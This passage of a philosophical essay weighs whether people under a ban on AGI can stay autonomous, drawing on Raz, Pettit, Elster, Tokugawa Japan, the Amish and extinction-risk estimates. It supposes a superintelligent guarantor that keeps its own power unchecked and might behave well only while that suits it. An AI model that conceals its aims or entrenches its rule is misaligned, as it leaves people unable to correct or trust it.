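Wall's example of a family farmer is more useful. Someone who has organised his whole life around a farm needs that particular option, which Wall calls "vital", and an office job would not replace it. An engineer in Alder or Birch who had spent twenty-five years trying to build AGI would lose a vital option on the day the ban began, while her granddaughter, who never started, would lose much less. People whose plans a ceiling interrupts therefore lose the most, and they are usually a minority even when the ceiling is popular.

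Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously* that Raz also thought autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of something good. On that view, people lose little when they lose a bad option. If building AGI would probably kill everyone, the engineer has lost nothing worth having, but if it would cure most diseases at a small risk, she and everyone else have lost a great deal. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz went too far in holding that bad options don't matter, and Wall thinks that some people may need them. Either way, how much people lose under the ban depends on a forecast about AGI. People in Alder can argue about that forecast and act on the result, whereas in Birch only the guarantor's forecast has any effect.

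### Who controls the choice

Raz's condition of independence separates the two countries more clearly. Two people may face the same choices, one because of a landslide and the other because someone deliberately interfered. Raz thought the interference always invades autonomy, while the landslide need not. Coercion can also insult a person by treating her as someone who cannot run her own life.

Raz made an exception for an ideal liberal state, whose laws do not insult people because it uses force to protect everyone's autonomy. Alder might be such a state, but it is harder to say whether Birch's guarantor could qualify. Raz was less concerned than most democrats with how rulers get their power, and he thought the symbolic importance of the vote might differ from country to country. He also argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people better follow the reasons that already apply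 to them by obeying it than by judging for themselves. A superintelligence that could reliably tell dangerous machines from harmless ones would easily meet this standard. But Raz allowed that in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Someone who accepts his account could defend or condemn Birch, depending on whether a people's future technology is one of those matters.

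Pettit's account is a much more direct objection to Birch's arrangement. In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher revived an idea from ancient Rome, that people are unfree when they live under domination, meaning another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. The usual example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if freedom only meant the absence of interference, slaves whose master mostly left them alone would have a good measure of it. In *Just freedom*, an interview with Prospect, Pettit says that nobody is free under another person's thumb, even if that person is really nice.

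In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture of freedom as open doors. A doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes is in control even if he leaves them all open, since people can walk through only if he lets them.

In Birch, then, the ban matters less than the guarantor's unchecked power. The guarantor forbids only AGI, but nothing in Birch could stop it from closing the schools or rewriting the marriage laws. Lifting the ban would let the hospitals have their medical system, but the guarantor would still have this power. Alder's inspectors might be clumsier and interfere with more laboratories without making anyone in Alder less free than the people of Birch.

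The people of Birch would not become autonomous if they stopped wanting AGI. Pettit uses Berlin's example of a prisoner who supposedly frees himself by learning to enjoy prison. Wall similarly imagines a person who gets everything he would have chosen but has no control over whether he gets it. His life goes well but still lacks something.

A referendum doesn't settle the matter in Alder's favour, because a majority can also oppress people. Pettit's "tough-luck test" asks whether those who dislike a law can put it down to bad luck, or have good reason to think that a hostile or indifferent power is behind it. An Alder chemist who voted against the ban can call the result tough luck if her side had an equal share of control and she can still criticise the ban in the press, challenge an inspector in court and campaign for another vote. If the ruling party wrote the ban to protect a friend's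 company, she has a grievance.

Living under Birch's guarantor differs from living under an ordinary state, even though people can't escape either. Pettit argues that a state doesn't dominate people merely by existing, because the worldwide system of states grew out of countless independent actions, and nobody designed it or keeps it going. On his account, a state dominates its people if they don't control how it uses its power. This argument doesn't clear Birch's guarantor of domination, because somebody built it, it maintains its own position, and the people of Birch have no control over how it uses its power.

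Another objection is that a large enough group of citizens could always band together against one person, so by Pettit's standard nobody in Alder is free either. But Pettit treats domination in any one choice as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. A mob in Alder would have to organise, evade the police and risk prison, while the guarantor could interfere without help and would have nobody to fear.

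### Tying oneself to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs them to let him go. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the Norwegian social theorist Elster, uses this story to explain how people can rationally limit their own future choices. Someone who expects to be weak later may show more control over his life by restricting his options in advance than by keeping them open.

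Elster's definition, as given by Verbeek (2007), is that a person commits herself if she acts now in a way that removes some of her later options, and if binding herself now is easier than resisting would be later. Elster also required the binding to work through something in the outside world, such as a rope, so a private resolution doesn't count. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional view that people make such commitments in a "cold" state to forestall "hot" decisions.

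If a bare majority can repeal Alder's ban on AGI next month, the ban expresses an intention but barely binds the country. Its citizens may have feared, as Ulysses did, that they would later act against their own judgment, in their case by building AGI in a panic about a rival or because a company had made extravagant promises. But the rope kept Ulysses on the ship only because he could not untie it. To bind itself in Elster's sense, Alder would have to make repeal slow or difficult, for example by requiring two referendums several years apart.

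Pettit could accept that. He insists that the people must be able to amend the rules that govern them, but he allows a referendum to require more than a simple majority, so that one group cannot easily strip others of their share of control.

The two accounts differ if Alder votes to hand its ban permanently to Birch's guarantor. On Elster's account, this looks like self-government, at least on the day of the vote. For Pettit, a hindrance reduces freedom even if the person welcomes it, so the citizens of Alder would have used their freedom to end it. Wall distinguishes a life that someone once chose autonomously from one in which she continues to make her own decisions, and he thinks only the second is autonomous. His example comes from John Stuart Mill, who believed that women entered Mormon polygamous marriages freely but compared those marriages to slavery. Wall accepts some binding promises,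 since an equal marriage also rules things out, but he thinks a promise should leave a person enough options to keep directing her life.

The story of Ulysses also makes choosing between an earlier and a later judgement look simpler than it is. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture adapted for the *Literary Review of Canada*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer they have good evidence. The goddess Circe has warned about the Sirens, and the bones of earlier sailors lie heaped around them. The crew also know that the danger has passed once the island is behind them, and they untie Ulysses. When a majority in Alder wants to lift the ban after thirty years, a salesman may have misled it, or it may know more about AI than the voters who adopted the ban.

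The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a related objection to comparing a country that lets judges enforce its constitution with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. Unlike the rope, a judge has to decide what the constitution means. A guarantor that must decide whether a medical system counts as AGI is in the same position. By appointing it, Alder would have submitted to somebody else's judgement on the question its people disagree about.

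Elster later became more cautious. In his 2000 book, also called *Ulysses Unbound*, he repeated a historian's remark that people in politics try to bind others and never themselves. His chapter on constitutions begins with the philosopher Spinoza, who approved of making some laws so firm that even a king could not repeal them, and cited the Persian law in the Book of Daniel. That story counts against the practice, because officials trick King Darius into signing a decree that condemns Daniel to the lions, and the king wants to save him but can't revoke it.

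### Could a superintelligence be like physics?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers the people of Birch a more hopeful comparison. The essay argues that humans obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics "doesn't coerce human will", and that a superintelligence could similarly run the world without taking over the decisions of weaker minds. It would have to aim for non-coercion and apply that aim to the world as it found it, keeping human institutions because they already existed, even if it could have designed better ones.

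Pettit would agree that physics does not dominate anyone. On his account, natural obstacles limit what people are capable of, but only another agent's control makes a choice unfree. Gravity did not grow stronger when engineers learned enough about air to build aeroplanes, whereas Birch's guarantor would tighten its enforcement against anyone who found a way round its ban. People can study physics and use what they learn, but learning too much about the forbidden subject would lead the guarantor to intervene.

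Even if the guarantor were like a law of physics, that would not show that the people of Birch are autonomous. Raz's man in the pit fell in by accident, so nobody coerced him, but he still can't lead a life of his own making. Wall argues that philosophers usually overestimate how much interference by other people matters compared with natural obstacles. On his view, it matters little whether the guarantor resembles physics, and the people of Birch should ask how much it takes away from them.

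An AI that followed only one fixed rule would be closer to a natural feature. Suppose the designers of Birch's guarantor had made it able only to find AGI projects and shut them down, and unable to alter that rule. Nobody in Birch would need to flatter it or worry about its moods. Since Pettit defines domination by the power to interfere more or less at will, a machine without discretion might not dominate anyone. It would be more like a minefield than a master. But a minefield is still not a natural feature, because somebody laid it, and the villagers beside it live with that person's decision long after he has died.

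Unlike a law of nature, the rule would also need interpreting. The guarantor would have to decide whether a hospital's computer counts as AGI, for example, and its designers could not have foreseen every case. They could leave little to interpret by writing the ban in physical terms, such as a maximum amount of computing power in one building. But that would also stop harmless projects, and it would fail if somebody learned to build AGI with less computing power.

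The machine would also be dangerous if the rule failed. To stop rivals for centuries, it would need abilities far beyond those of any human government, so the people of Birch would have to trust that its designers had really fixed the rule. Physicists can test gravity whenever they like and have found no sign that it changes, but the people of Birch have only thirty years of good conduct to go on, and a machine that clever might be behaving well only while it suits it. The machine is more like a ruler with one interest than a law of nature. A fixed rule would reduce the danger of abuse, but it would also remove the one advantage of having a ruler, who might listen to a petition about the hospital.

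### People born under the ceiling

Nobody under thirty in Alder voted for the ban, and eventually no living person will have done so. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks a similar question about why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have such power over living Americans. Part of his answer is that some inherited rules make self-government possible. A generation that had to invent elections before it could hold one would not be freer than its parents. A ban on AGI isn't obviously a rule of this kind, although it might be if AGI would end elections.

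*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned children who had inherited a ceiling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers kept their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, at home after the eighth grade because they believed that high school would endanger their salvation. A county court fined each father five dollars, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that applying the law to them violated their freedom of religion.

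Wisconsin had argued that some Amish children would leave the church and be badly equipped for life outside it. Chief Justice Warren Burger called this "highly speculative", because the state had produced no specific evidence of how many left and he expected employers to want people with Amish skills and work habits. Justice Byron White joined the decision but found the case close. Some of these children, he wrote, might wish to become nuclear physicists, ballet dancers or computer programmers, and would need formal training.

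Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had considered only the parents and the state. He thought the children should be heard, since their futures were at stake, and he cited reports that 30 to 50 percent of members had left some Amish communities. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she agreed with her parents. Douglas therefore accepted the ruling for her father and dissented over the other two. Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, so their rights decided the case.

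The philosopher Joel Feinberg built a broader principle on this kind of case in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). A child can't yet exercise some adult rights, but other people can violate them in advance. Cutting off a baby's legs, for example, would violate the baby's right to walk down the street years later. In Feinberg's view, parents and governments should hold such rights in trust and not close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats *Yoder* as the test case for this right.

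No upbringing can keep every option open. A child who spends her afternoons at the piano is not learning to drive a team of horses, and someone raised in a city would find it very hard to become Amish at thirty. Feinberg's principle works better as a warning against permanently closing important options than as an instruction to give children as many options as possible.

On that reading, Alder can treat its children fairly without lifting the ban. A girl born there will be able to vote on it at eighteen, but she can vote sensibly only if her school has taught her what AGI is and why people disagreed about it. A girl born in Birch would not have that choice, however good her education. Her future is closed in one respect from birth, though Feinberg's principle would also count against a country that let its engineers build something likely to kill her before she grew up.

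### Is a right to leave enough?

The freedom to leave may not be enough to make a ceiling acceptable if people have no say over it. An Amish teenager who dislikes the rules can decline baptism and move to town, but not everyone can leave so easily. In 1748 David Hume mocked a similar argument, that a poor peasant consents to his government by staying in the country. He said we might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, though he would drown if he left.

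Leaving is a real option only if a person has somewhere to go and can make a life there. The Amish teenager has a town nearby, but she lacks the high-school education that most of its jobs require. If she leaves after baptism, she also faces shunning. If the ban covered the whole world, a right to leave would help the people of Birch even less than it helps her.

Suppose Birch's guarantor let anyone move to a country where AGI was legal. Raz would probably consider this a large improvement, because people who wanted a different life could have it. It would matter most to the engineer who lost her vital option. Pettit also values the ability to leave, and lists the right to divorce among the protections that the law should give people in vulnerable positions. Divorce protects a wife partly because a court will grant it against her husband's wishes. In Birch, the guarantor would control the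 harbour as well as the laboratories, so people could leave only while it let them. The galaxy without AGI has a similar weakness, because its settlers would choose to enter but their children would have no way out.

*Yoder* itself shows that being able to challenge the state in court gives a protection that the right to leave doesn't. Wisconsin prosecuted the three fathers, but they contested the charges, eventually won, and got what they wanted without having to leave. The Amish are far weaker than the country that protects them, but they can argue with it before judges it has promised to obey. Birch has no such court, and even if it had one, a guarantor that could ignore any ruling would obey only by choice.

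### The case for an imposed limit

Outsiders may still sometimes be justified in imposing a ceiling. Mill argued that the only good reason for using force against someone is to prevent harm to others. Raz bases this harm principle on autonomy itself in *Freedom and Autonomy*, a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*. An engineer who built AGI in a garage might endanger millions of people who never agreed to the risk, so she couldn't claim that the project was her own business. The Supreme Court exempted the Amish partly because nothing suggested that their way of life harmed anyone, and it acknowledged that a state might step in where parents' decisions threatened a child's health or safety.

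But the harm principle is a guide to what somebody may stop, and it does not settle who should stop it. Anyone may take the keys from a drunk driver, but doing so does not entitle them to keep the car and decide permanently who may drive.

A stronger argument is that people have to survive before they can govern themselves. Wall thinks it can be right to narrow a person's options for a while if her life will be more autonomous overall. A people might reason the same way and give up AGI to protect its next ten thousand years. Raz's example of the hunted woman also supports this argument. If rival laboratories might destroy everyone at any moment, people would have little attention for anything but staying alive, and an imposed ban could let them direct their own lives again.

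On its own, however, this argument would justify almost any regime that kept people alive, including the surveillance state in Tegmark's "1984". It also needs an estimate of how likely the disaster is and a reason to think that nothing milder would prevent it. If Alder's inspectors can enforce the ban well enough, survival is no reason to prefer Birch's guarantor. If they would sooner or later miss something, as Goertzel's case for an AI Nanny assumes, the people of Birch may be better off. Philosophy cannot settle which is true, because that depends on how well human institutions work.

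Even a justified ceiling can leave people unfree. Pettit counts a hindrance as a loss of freedom whether or not it is morally right, which seems the sensible way to use the word. Officials who rightly quarantine a sick traveller are still confining him, and they owe him his release when he recovers. The doctor who decides whether he has recovered gains nothing by keeping him confined, and the traveller can ask for a second opinion. In Birch, only the guarantor can declare that the danger has passed, and it would lose its reason to rule by doing so.

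## Can a civilization still develop under a ceiling?

The people of Birch could be unfree and still do well. Whether a civilization develops under a ceiling is a separate question from whether it governs itself. It can develop in at least five ways: by becoming more numerous, richer per head, more knowledgeable, fairer in how it treats and governs its members, or better at surviving shocks such as famine, plague and invasion.

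One of these can improve while another gets worse. The Black Death killed around a third of Britain's people in the mid-fourteenth century. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) estimates that British income per head then rose by about 40 percent in fifty years, as the survivors had more land each.

### Mill's stationary state

Early economists expected growth to end one day and dreaded it. Adam Smith thought that ordinary people would live poorly in any country that had stopped getting richer. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), agreed that growth would end. He thought the richest countries were always close to a "stationary state", in which capital and population stop increasing, and that only new inventions and investment abroad kept postponing it. But he expected it to be, on the whole, "a very considerable improvement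 on our present condition".

Mill disliked a society in which everyone was trying to get ahead by treading on everyone else. He saw little point in rich people being able to buy twice as many things that mainly showed how rich they were. He thought poor people in advanced countries needed a better distribution of wealth, which they would get only if families had fewer children. He also suggested limiting inheritances. People would then have the leisure to improve what he called the Art of Living, and human improvement would continue after capital and population stopped growing.

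Supporters of technology ceilings can share Mill's hopes, but his argument doesn't easily apply to ceilings. Mill wanted capital and population to stop growing while invention continued. Machines would then shorten the working day, which he doubted they had yet done for anybody. A technology ceiling stops some kinds of invention and lets capital and population grow. Anyone who expects Mill's leisured society under a ceiling has to hope that it doesn't forbid the machines that would save the most labour, and a ban on advanced AI probably would.

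Noel Perrin claimed that Tokugawa Japan had shown that a "no-growth economy" could be both prosperous and civilized. Watt, reviewing Perrin's book, could not see how the episode proved this. He was right to doubt it, and a simpler objection than the ones he raised is that the Japanese economy grew.

### Growth in Tokugawa Japan

Bassino and colleagues estimated Japan's population and income per person over more than a thousand years. The incomes below are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries.

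| Year | Population | Income per head | Share of British income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 17.0 million | $667 | 62% |
| 1721 | 31.3 million | $675 | 42% |
| 1804 | 30.7 million | $828 | 40% |
| 1846 | 32.2 million | $903 | 30% |
| 1874 | 34.5 million | $1,011 | 24% |

The population nearly doubled in the first 120 years, while income per head hardly changed. After 1721 the population barely grew for more than a century, and by 1846 income per head had risen by a third. Much of the growth came from crafts and trade in the countryside.

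The later period looks a little like Mill's stationary state, with a steady population and improving methods, but hunger helped limit the population, whereas Mill had expected prudence to do so. Famines in the 1780s and 1830s killed large numbers of people. Cold weather hit eastern Japan hardest, while the population in the west kept growing.

The income figures are rough because officials counted people and harvests but nobody counted the output of crafts and services. Bassino and colleagues inferred that output from population density and the share of people living in towns. They took the strength of those links from Japanese data for 1874 to 1909, after the country had opened to trade. If the links were weaker before then, the estimates for the Tokugawa period could be wrong. But the harvest figures don't depend on that assumption, and they also show growth, with farm output per head rising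 by a third between 1721 and 1846.

Japan overtook China and India in income per head as incomes there declined. Chinese income per head fell from about $950 in 1720 to $600 in 1850. Britain grew much faster than Japan, however, and Japanese income fell relative to Britain's, from about three-fifths of the British level to less than a third.

The limits on guns probably did little direct harm to the economy, since farmers kept the guns they needed, but they may have done less obvious harm. In 1774 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a more accurate way to bore cannon, and a similar machine soon made cylinders that fitted the pistons of the new steam engines. Japan had little demand for large guns at the time, and so less reason to develop such a machine. It also lacked much else that made Britain's industrial revolution possible, so gun-making can explain only a small part of the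 industrial gap between the two countries.

### Schools, mathematics and Dutch books

Knowledge grew under the Tokugawa as well. Village and temple schools taught children to read, write and use an abacus. The sociologist Ronald Dore estimated that by 1868 roughly 40 percent of boys and 10 percent of girls had received some schooling, a high share for a country that had not yet industrialized.

Japanese mathematicians built their own tradition, called wasan. In 1683, about ten years before Leibniz did in Europe, Seki Takakazu described determinants, numbers that help solve several equations at once. Amateurs painted geometry problems on wooden tablets and hung them in shrines and temples. But wasan had little contact with physics or engineering, and it contributed much less to new machines than European mathematics did.

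Japanese scholars also relied on foreign work. Seki built on Chinese algebra, and doctors learned from the Dutch at Nagasaki. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban on foreign books, except for those about Christianity. In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku compared a Dutch anatomy book with a body being dissected and saw that its drawings matched, unlike the Chinese texts he had trained on. He and his colleagues published a translation of the Dutch book three years later. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū, who drew on both traditions, removed a breast tumour under general anaesthetic, about forty years before Western surgeons began to use ether.

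Such a narrow channel could also delay useful medicine. Smallpox vaccine reached Manila and Canton in 1805, but the material that Dutch ships brought to Nagasaki had lost its strength on the voyage, and doctors there did not succeed with it until 1849. Children died of smallpox in the meantime who might have lived if Japan had traded freely. This harm came from closing the country, and a government could have limited guns without doing that.

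### What Perry's ships exposed

Japan was least prepared for a shock from outside. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steam-powered, into the bay below Edo and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger fleet early the next year, and the shogunate agreed to open two ports. Under further treaties in 1858, foreigners in Japan answered to their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. Japan also lost control of its tariffs and did not fully regain it until 1911.

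Watt wrote that the Japanese had only medieval weapons for defense. This is an exaggeration, because they had matchlocks and some cannon, but nothing that could stop a steamship firing explosive shells.

Mill recognised this danger. He thought more production did little good in itself once a country was rich, but that, for the sake of its independence, a country "should not fall much behind its neighbours". That is a large exception to his case for the stationary state. If one country alone stops growing, it has to trust its neighbours to stop too or leave it alone. A worldwide ceiling would remove this danger unless someone cheated, which is one reason people who want to limit AI usually want the limit to apply everywhere.

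The shogunate's politics made things worse. In 1791 the scholar Hayashi Shihei finished publishing a book that called for stronger coastal defences, and the next year officials confined him to his brother's house and destroyed the printing blocks. The Dutch king advised the shogun to open the country in 1844, and in 1852 the Dutch at Nagasaki warned that an American fleet was coming. The shogunate had decades of warning, but it punished people for discussing its policy in public, so it had little chance to learn that the policy had become dangerous. In this respect, political improvement and the ability to survive shocks are closely connected.

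Japan recovered quickly partly because it had kept learning and had schools, craftsmen and people who could read foreign books. In the early 1850s the Saga domain was casting iron cannon in a furnace that its engineers had built from a Dutch textbook, and in 1905 the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet. Japan also recovered because Perry wanted trade more than territory, which a people under a ceiling can't count on from a foreign power.

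### More Amish, fewer farms

The Amish refuse many more technologies than Tokugawa Japan did, and their numbers have grown much faster. In 1932 a geography student named Lyle Fletcher doubted that the Amish of Holmes County, Ohio, could survive the arrival of the car. The Amish there had thirteen church districts in 1920 and have nearly 270 today, according to Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn’t Know About Ohio’s Largest Amish Community*.

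Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. At a steady growth rate, the population would double in 9 × ln 2 / ln(421,200/318,390), or about 22 years. Almost all the growth comes from families that average five or more children, and most of those children join the church.

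The estimate rose by only 10,245 in the latest year, and at that rate the population would take 28 years to double. One year is weak evidence, because the estimates are partly guesswork. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, criticized the college for basing them on the number of church districts, which vary widely in size. Between 2025 and 2026 the number of districts rose by 5.5 percent while the estimated population rose by 2.5 percent, so either districts are getting smaller or one of the figures is wrong.

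The Amish can no longer find enough farmland at prices they can afford, and many have moved into trades that need less land. Elizabethtown College's *Occupations* calls this shift the biggest change in Amish society in the last century. In Holmes County, 71 percent of the men in the 1965 Amish directory were farmers or farm labourers. According to Amish America's summary of a study by Joseph Donnermeyer and Henry Troyer, only 11.4 percent of household heads who gave an occupation in the 2025 directory worked in agriculture, and about a third worked in carpentry or construction. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, 41 percent still farm.

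The move has apparently raised incomes. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024) reports that household income among 27-year-olds from poorer homes in Holmes County rose by 24 percent after inflation between 2005 and 2019, the largest rise of any American county. Less than half of the county is Amish, so the figure also reflects their neighbours. Mark Partridge, an economist who has studied the county, attributes much of the county's success to companies and cousins who routinely help each other.

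Amish workshops also invent things. Craftsmen buy an ordinary kitchen blender and replace its electric motor with one that runs on compressed air. But their churches forbid high school and college, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, so they leave most science to other people. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, guesses that they live about fifty years behind other Americans. Yet many farmers plant genetically engineered corn so they can keep using older machines. Corn borers topple ordinary stalks, which then have to be pitched by hand. The engineered corn resists the insect, which saves farmers from buying a modern harvester.

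Moral improvement is the hardest kind to measure. According to Elizabethtown College, the Amish believe that limits bring belonging and dignity and are necessary for happiness. If they are right, they may be better than most people at Mill's Art of Living. Most of their young people stay, which is some evidence for this, although leaving is hard.

Both peoples learned much of what they knew from outsiders. If a ceiling covered all humanity, the only possible outside source of knowledge would be the guarantor, if it were a superintelligence. Goertzel's AI Nanny would help to cure diseases, but people under Tegmark's Gatekeeper would have to make their own discoveries.

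### Would a permanent halt be a catastrophe?

Some philosophers think that permanently stopping technological development would be nearly as bad as dying out. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction. He defines it as humanity surviving but never reaching technological maturity, the stage at which it can produce things and control nature almost as well as the laws of physics allow.

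His reasoning depends on how much humanity could still achieve. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a mature civilization could settle other star systems, cure its diseases and support far more people living far better lives. A civilization that stops developing early loses nearly all of that, even if its people are content. Toby Ord argues similarly in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so permanently giving up further technology would probably be one.

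Mill would have questioned the goal, since he saw no merit in a larger population that was not also better or happier. Someone who agrees with him may doubt that a comfortable world lasting a million years is a catastrophe for anyone. Bostrom and Ord can answer that people in that world would still die of diseases they might have learned to cure. But much of their case rests on the value of people who would never exist under the ceiling, and philosophers disagree about whether failing to create happy people is a loss.

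The argument also applies less clearly to a ban on one technology. Nobody knows whether people under a ban on superintelligence could reach most of what physics allows on their own, only more slowly. If they could, they would not be stagnating, but if some discoveries require a mind far beyond theirs, the ban would permanently limit their progress.

Bostrom's own reasoning supports a temporary halt. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* calculated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the future might last for billions of years and ten million is less than one percent of that. By the same arithmetic, a two-century ban would be worthwhile if it made disaster even slightly less likely.

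The calculation is different for anyone who cares mainly about people alive now. Everyone living today would die during a two-century ban, some of them from illnesses that a more capable AI might have cured. Bostrom acknowledged in the same paper that speed matters more on this view. Max More made the same objection to relinquishment, and supporters of a ceiling cannot eliminate it. They can only argue that the people alive now would also be the ones to die if the technology went wrong.

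### How dangerous is waiting?

A halt also leaves people exposed for longer to natural disasters that new technology might have protected them from. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to estimate how large this danger could be.

If natural causes have the same chance μ of wiping out humanity every year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). If μ were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a rate that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. Using the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

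The chance of extinction during a ceiling that lasts t years is 1 − e^(−μt):

| Highest natural risk per year | Over 200 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 1.4% | 6.9% | 51% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.23% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 1.1% |

These are upper limits, and the real risks are probably smaller. Goertzel's nanny would hand over power within 200 years, and the chance of natural extinction before then is at most about 1.4 percent. Over kh's 1,000-year ban, it is at most about 7 percent.

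A long record of survival may reflect luck, because only a species that has survived can do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how humans came to do science, and in most, luck could distort the result only a little. In the simplest model, it raised the limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 at most. The exception was a model in which humans needed a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years before any of them could study the question. The researchers thought this implausible because some lucky group would surely have been able to study it sooner.

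The limits apply only to extinction. A volcanic winter that killed half of humanity would not count, and neither would a famine like those of Tokugawa Japan. The level of the ceiling matters for these disasters. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, so people held at today's level of technology would have some defence against an impact, unlike people with medieval tools.

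Man-made dangers are a much bigger worry. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that they can offer no such guarantee against nuclear war or engineered germs, which earlier humans never faced. A civilization that stopped developing technology today would still have its nuclear warheads. If those and other man-made dangers together had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilization each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cumulative risk would be 18 percent over 200 years and 63 percent over 1,000.

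In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called such dangers "state risks" because they build up the longer people remain in a given state. Building a superintelligence is mostly a "step risk", which people run once, during the transition. Those who want to build it can argue that it would end the state risks by preventing wars and plagues. A ceiling is safer only if it avoids more danger from AI than it adds by prolonging people's exposure to existing dangers. Natural dangers are too small to decide this over a couple of centuries, so the argument depends on nuclear weapons, germs and how well people can control both without more powerful machines.

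### Breadth and height

A ceiling also has a height, which is how far people may take a given technology, but breadth seems to have mattered more in the historical cases. Japan's economy grew while the Tokugawa held gun-making far below the European level. Closing the country did much more damage because it affected everything that might have arrived by ship, from vaccine to steam engines. Occupied Germany and Japan grew fast although their occupiers forbade them to make aircraft, partly because aircraft designers could design trains instead.

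The Amish may not be a real counterexample, even though they limit many technologies at once and still prosper. Their ceiling doesn't stop anyone else from working on those technologies, and they can buy or hire much of what results. So it limits what they can own much more than what they can benefit from.

There are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways, so this is a tendency, not a law. It also assumes that a lower limit on a technology doesn't affect many more fields than a higher one. That was roughly true of guns, because a better matchlock doesn't help anyone make cloth or cure smallpox, but it isn't true of AI, which people use in nearly every kind of research. A ban on machines far more capable than humans might leave scientists with excellent tools. A lower limit, such as a strict cap on computing power, could slow work in medicine, physics and engineering at once,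 even though it formally restricted only one technology.

### What a limit on AI would forgo

Results from late 2026 give some idea of what a ceiling on AI might delay. If governments had frozen AI at the abilities it had a year earlier, mathematicians would probably still be waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that AI helped to prove in November. They would also lack a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved it in October. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since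 the late 1970s.

The loss would go beyond a few famous problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fifty unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 right, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. Physicists who can check ideas that cheaply will check many more. Over two centuries under a low limit, the discoveries people would miss could easily exceed everything Tokugawa Japan missed by closing its ports.

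So far these are mostly gains in knowledge. The proof that VP ≠ VNP has made few people richer or healthier, although mathematical results sometimes become useful decades later. Medicine has had more immediate benefits from much simpler systems. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists working with AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it. That system only reads X-ray images, so a ban on AGI would not affect it.

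The same abilities can also make people less safe. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that the companies had restricted access to their findings on weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank payments and private messages. They had already told the government about the weaknesses and saw no immediate threat to the public. A limit that prevented such discoveries would also have prevented some of the mathematics, because finding a flaw in a code and finding a proof take much the same skill.

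The largest danger a ceiling would guard against is human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. His estimate is one person's judgement, and nobody can check it against a track record, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could for natural hazards. But if it is anywhere near right, the risk is far greater than the natural one, which is only about 0.07 percent over the same ten years even at the highest rate of 1 in 14,000 a year. A 200-year ban that cut Hubinger's 10 percent by a seventh would offset two centuries of natural risk at that rate.

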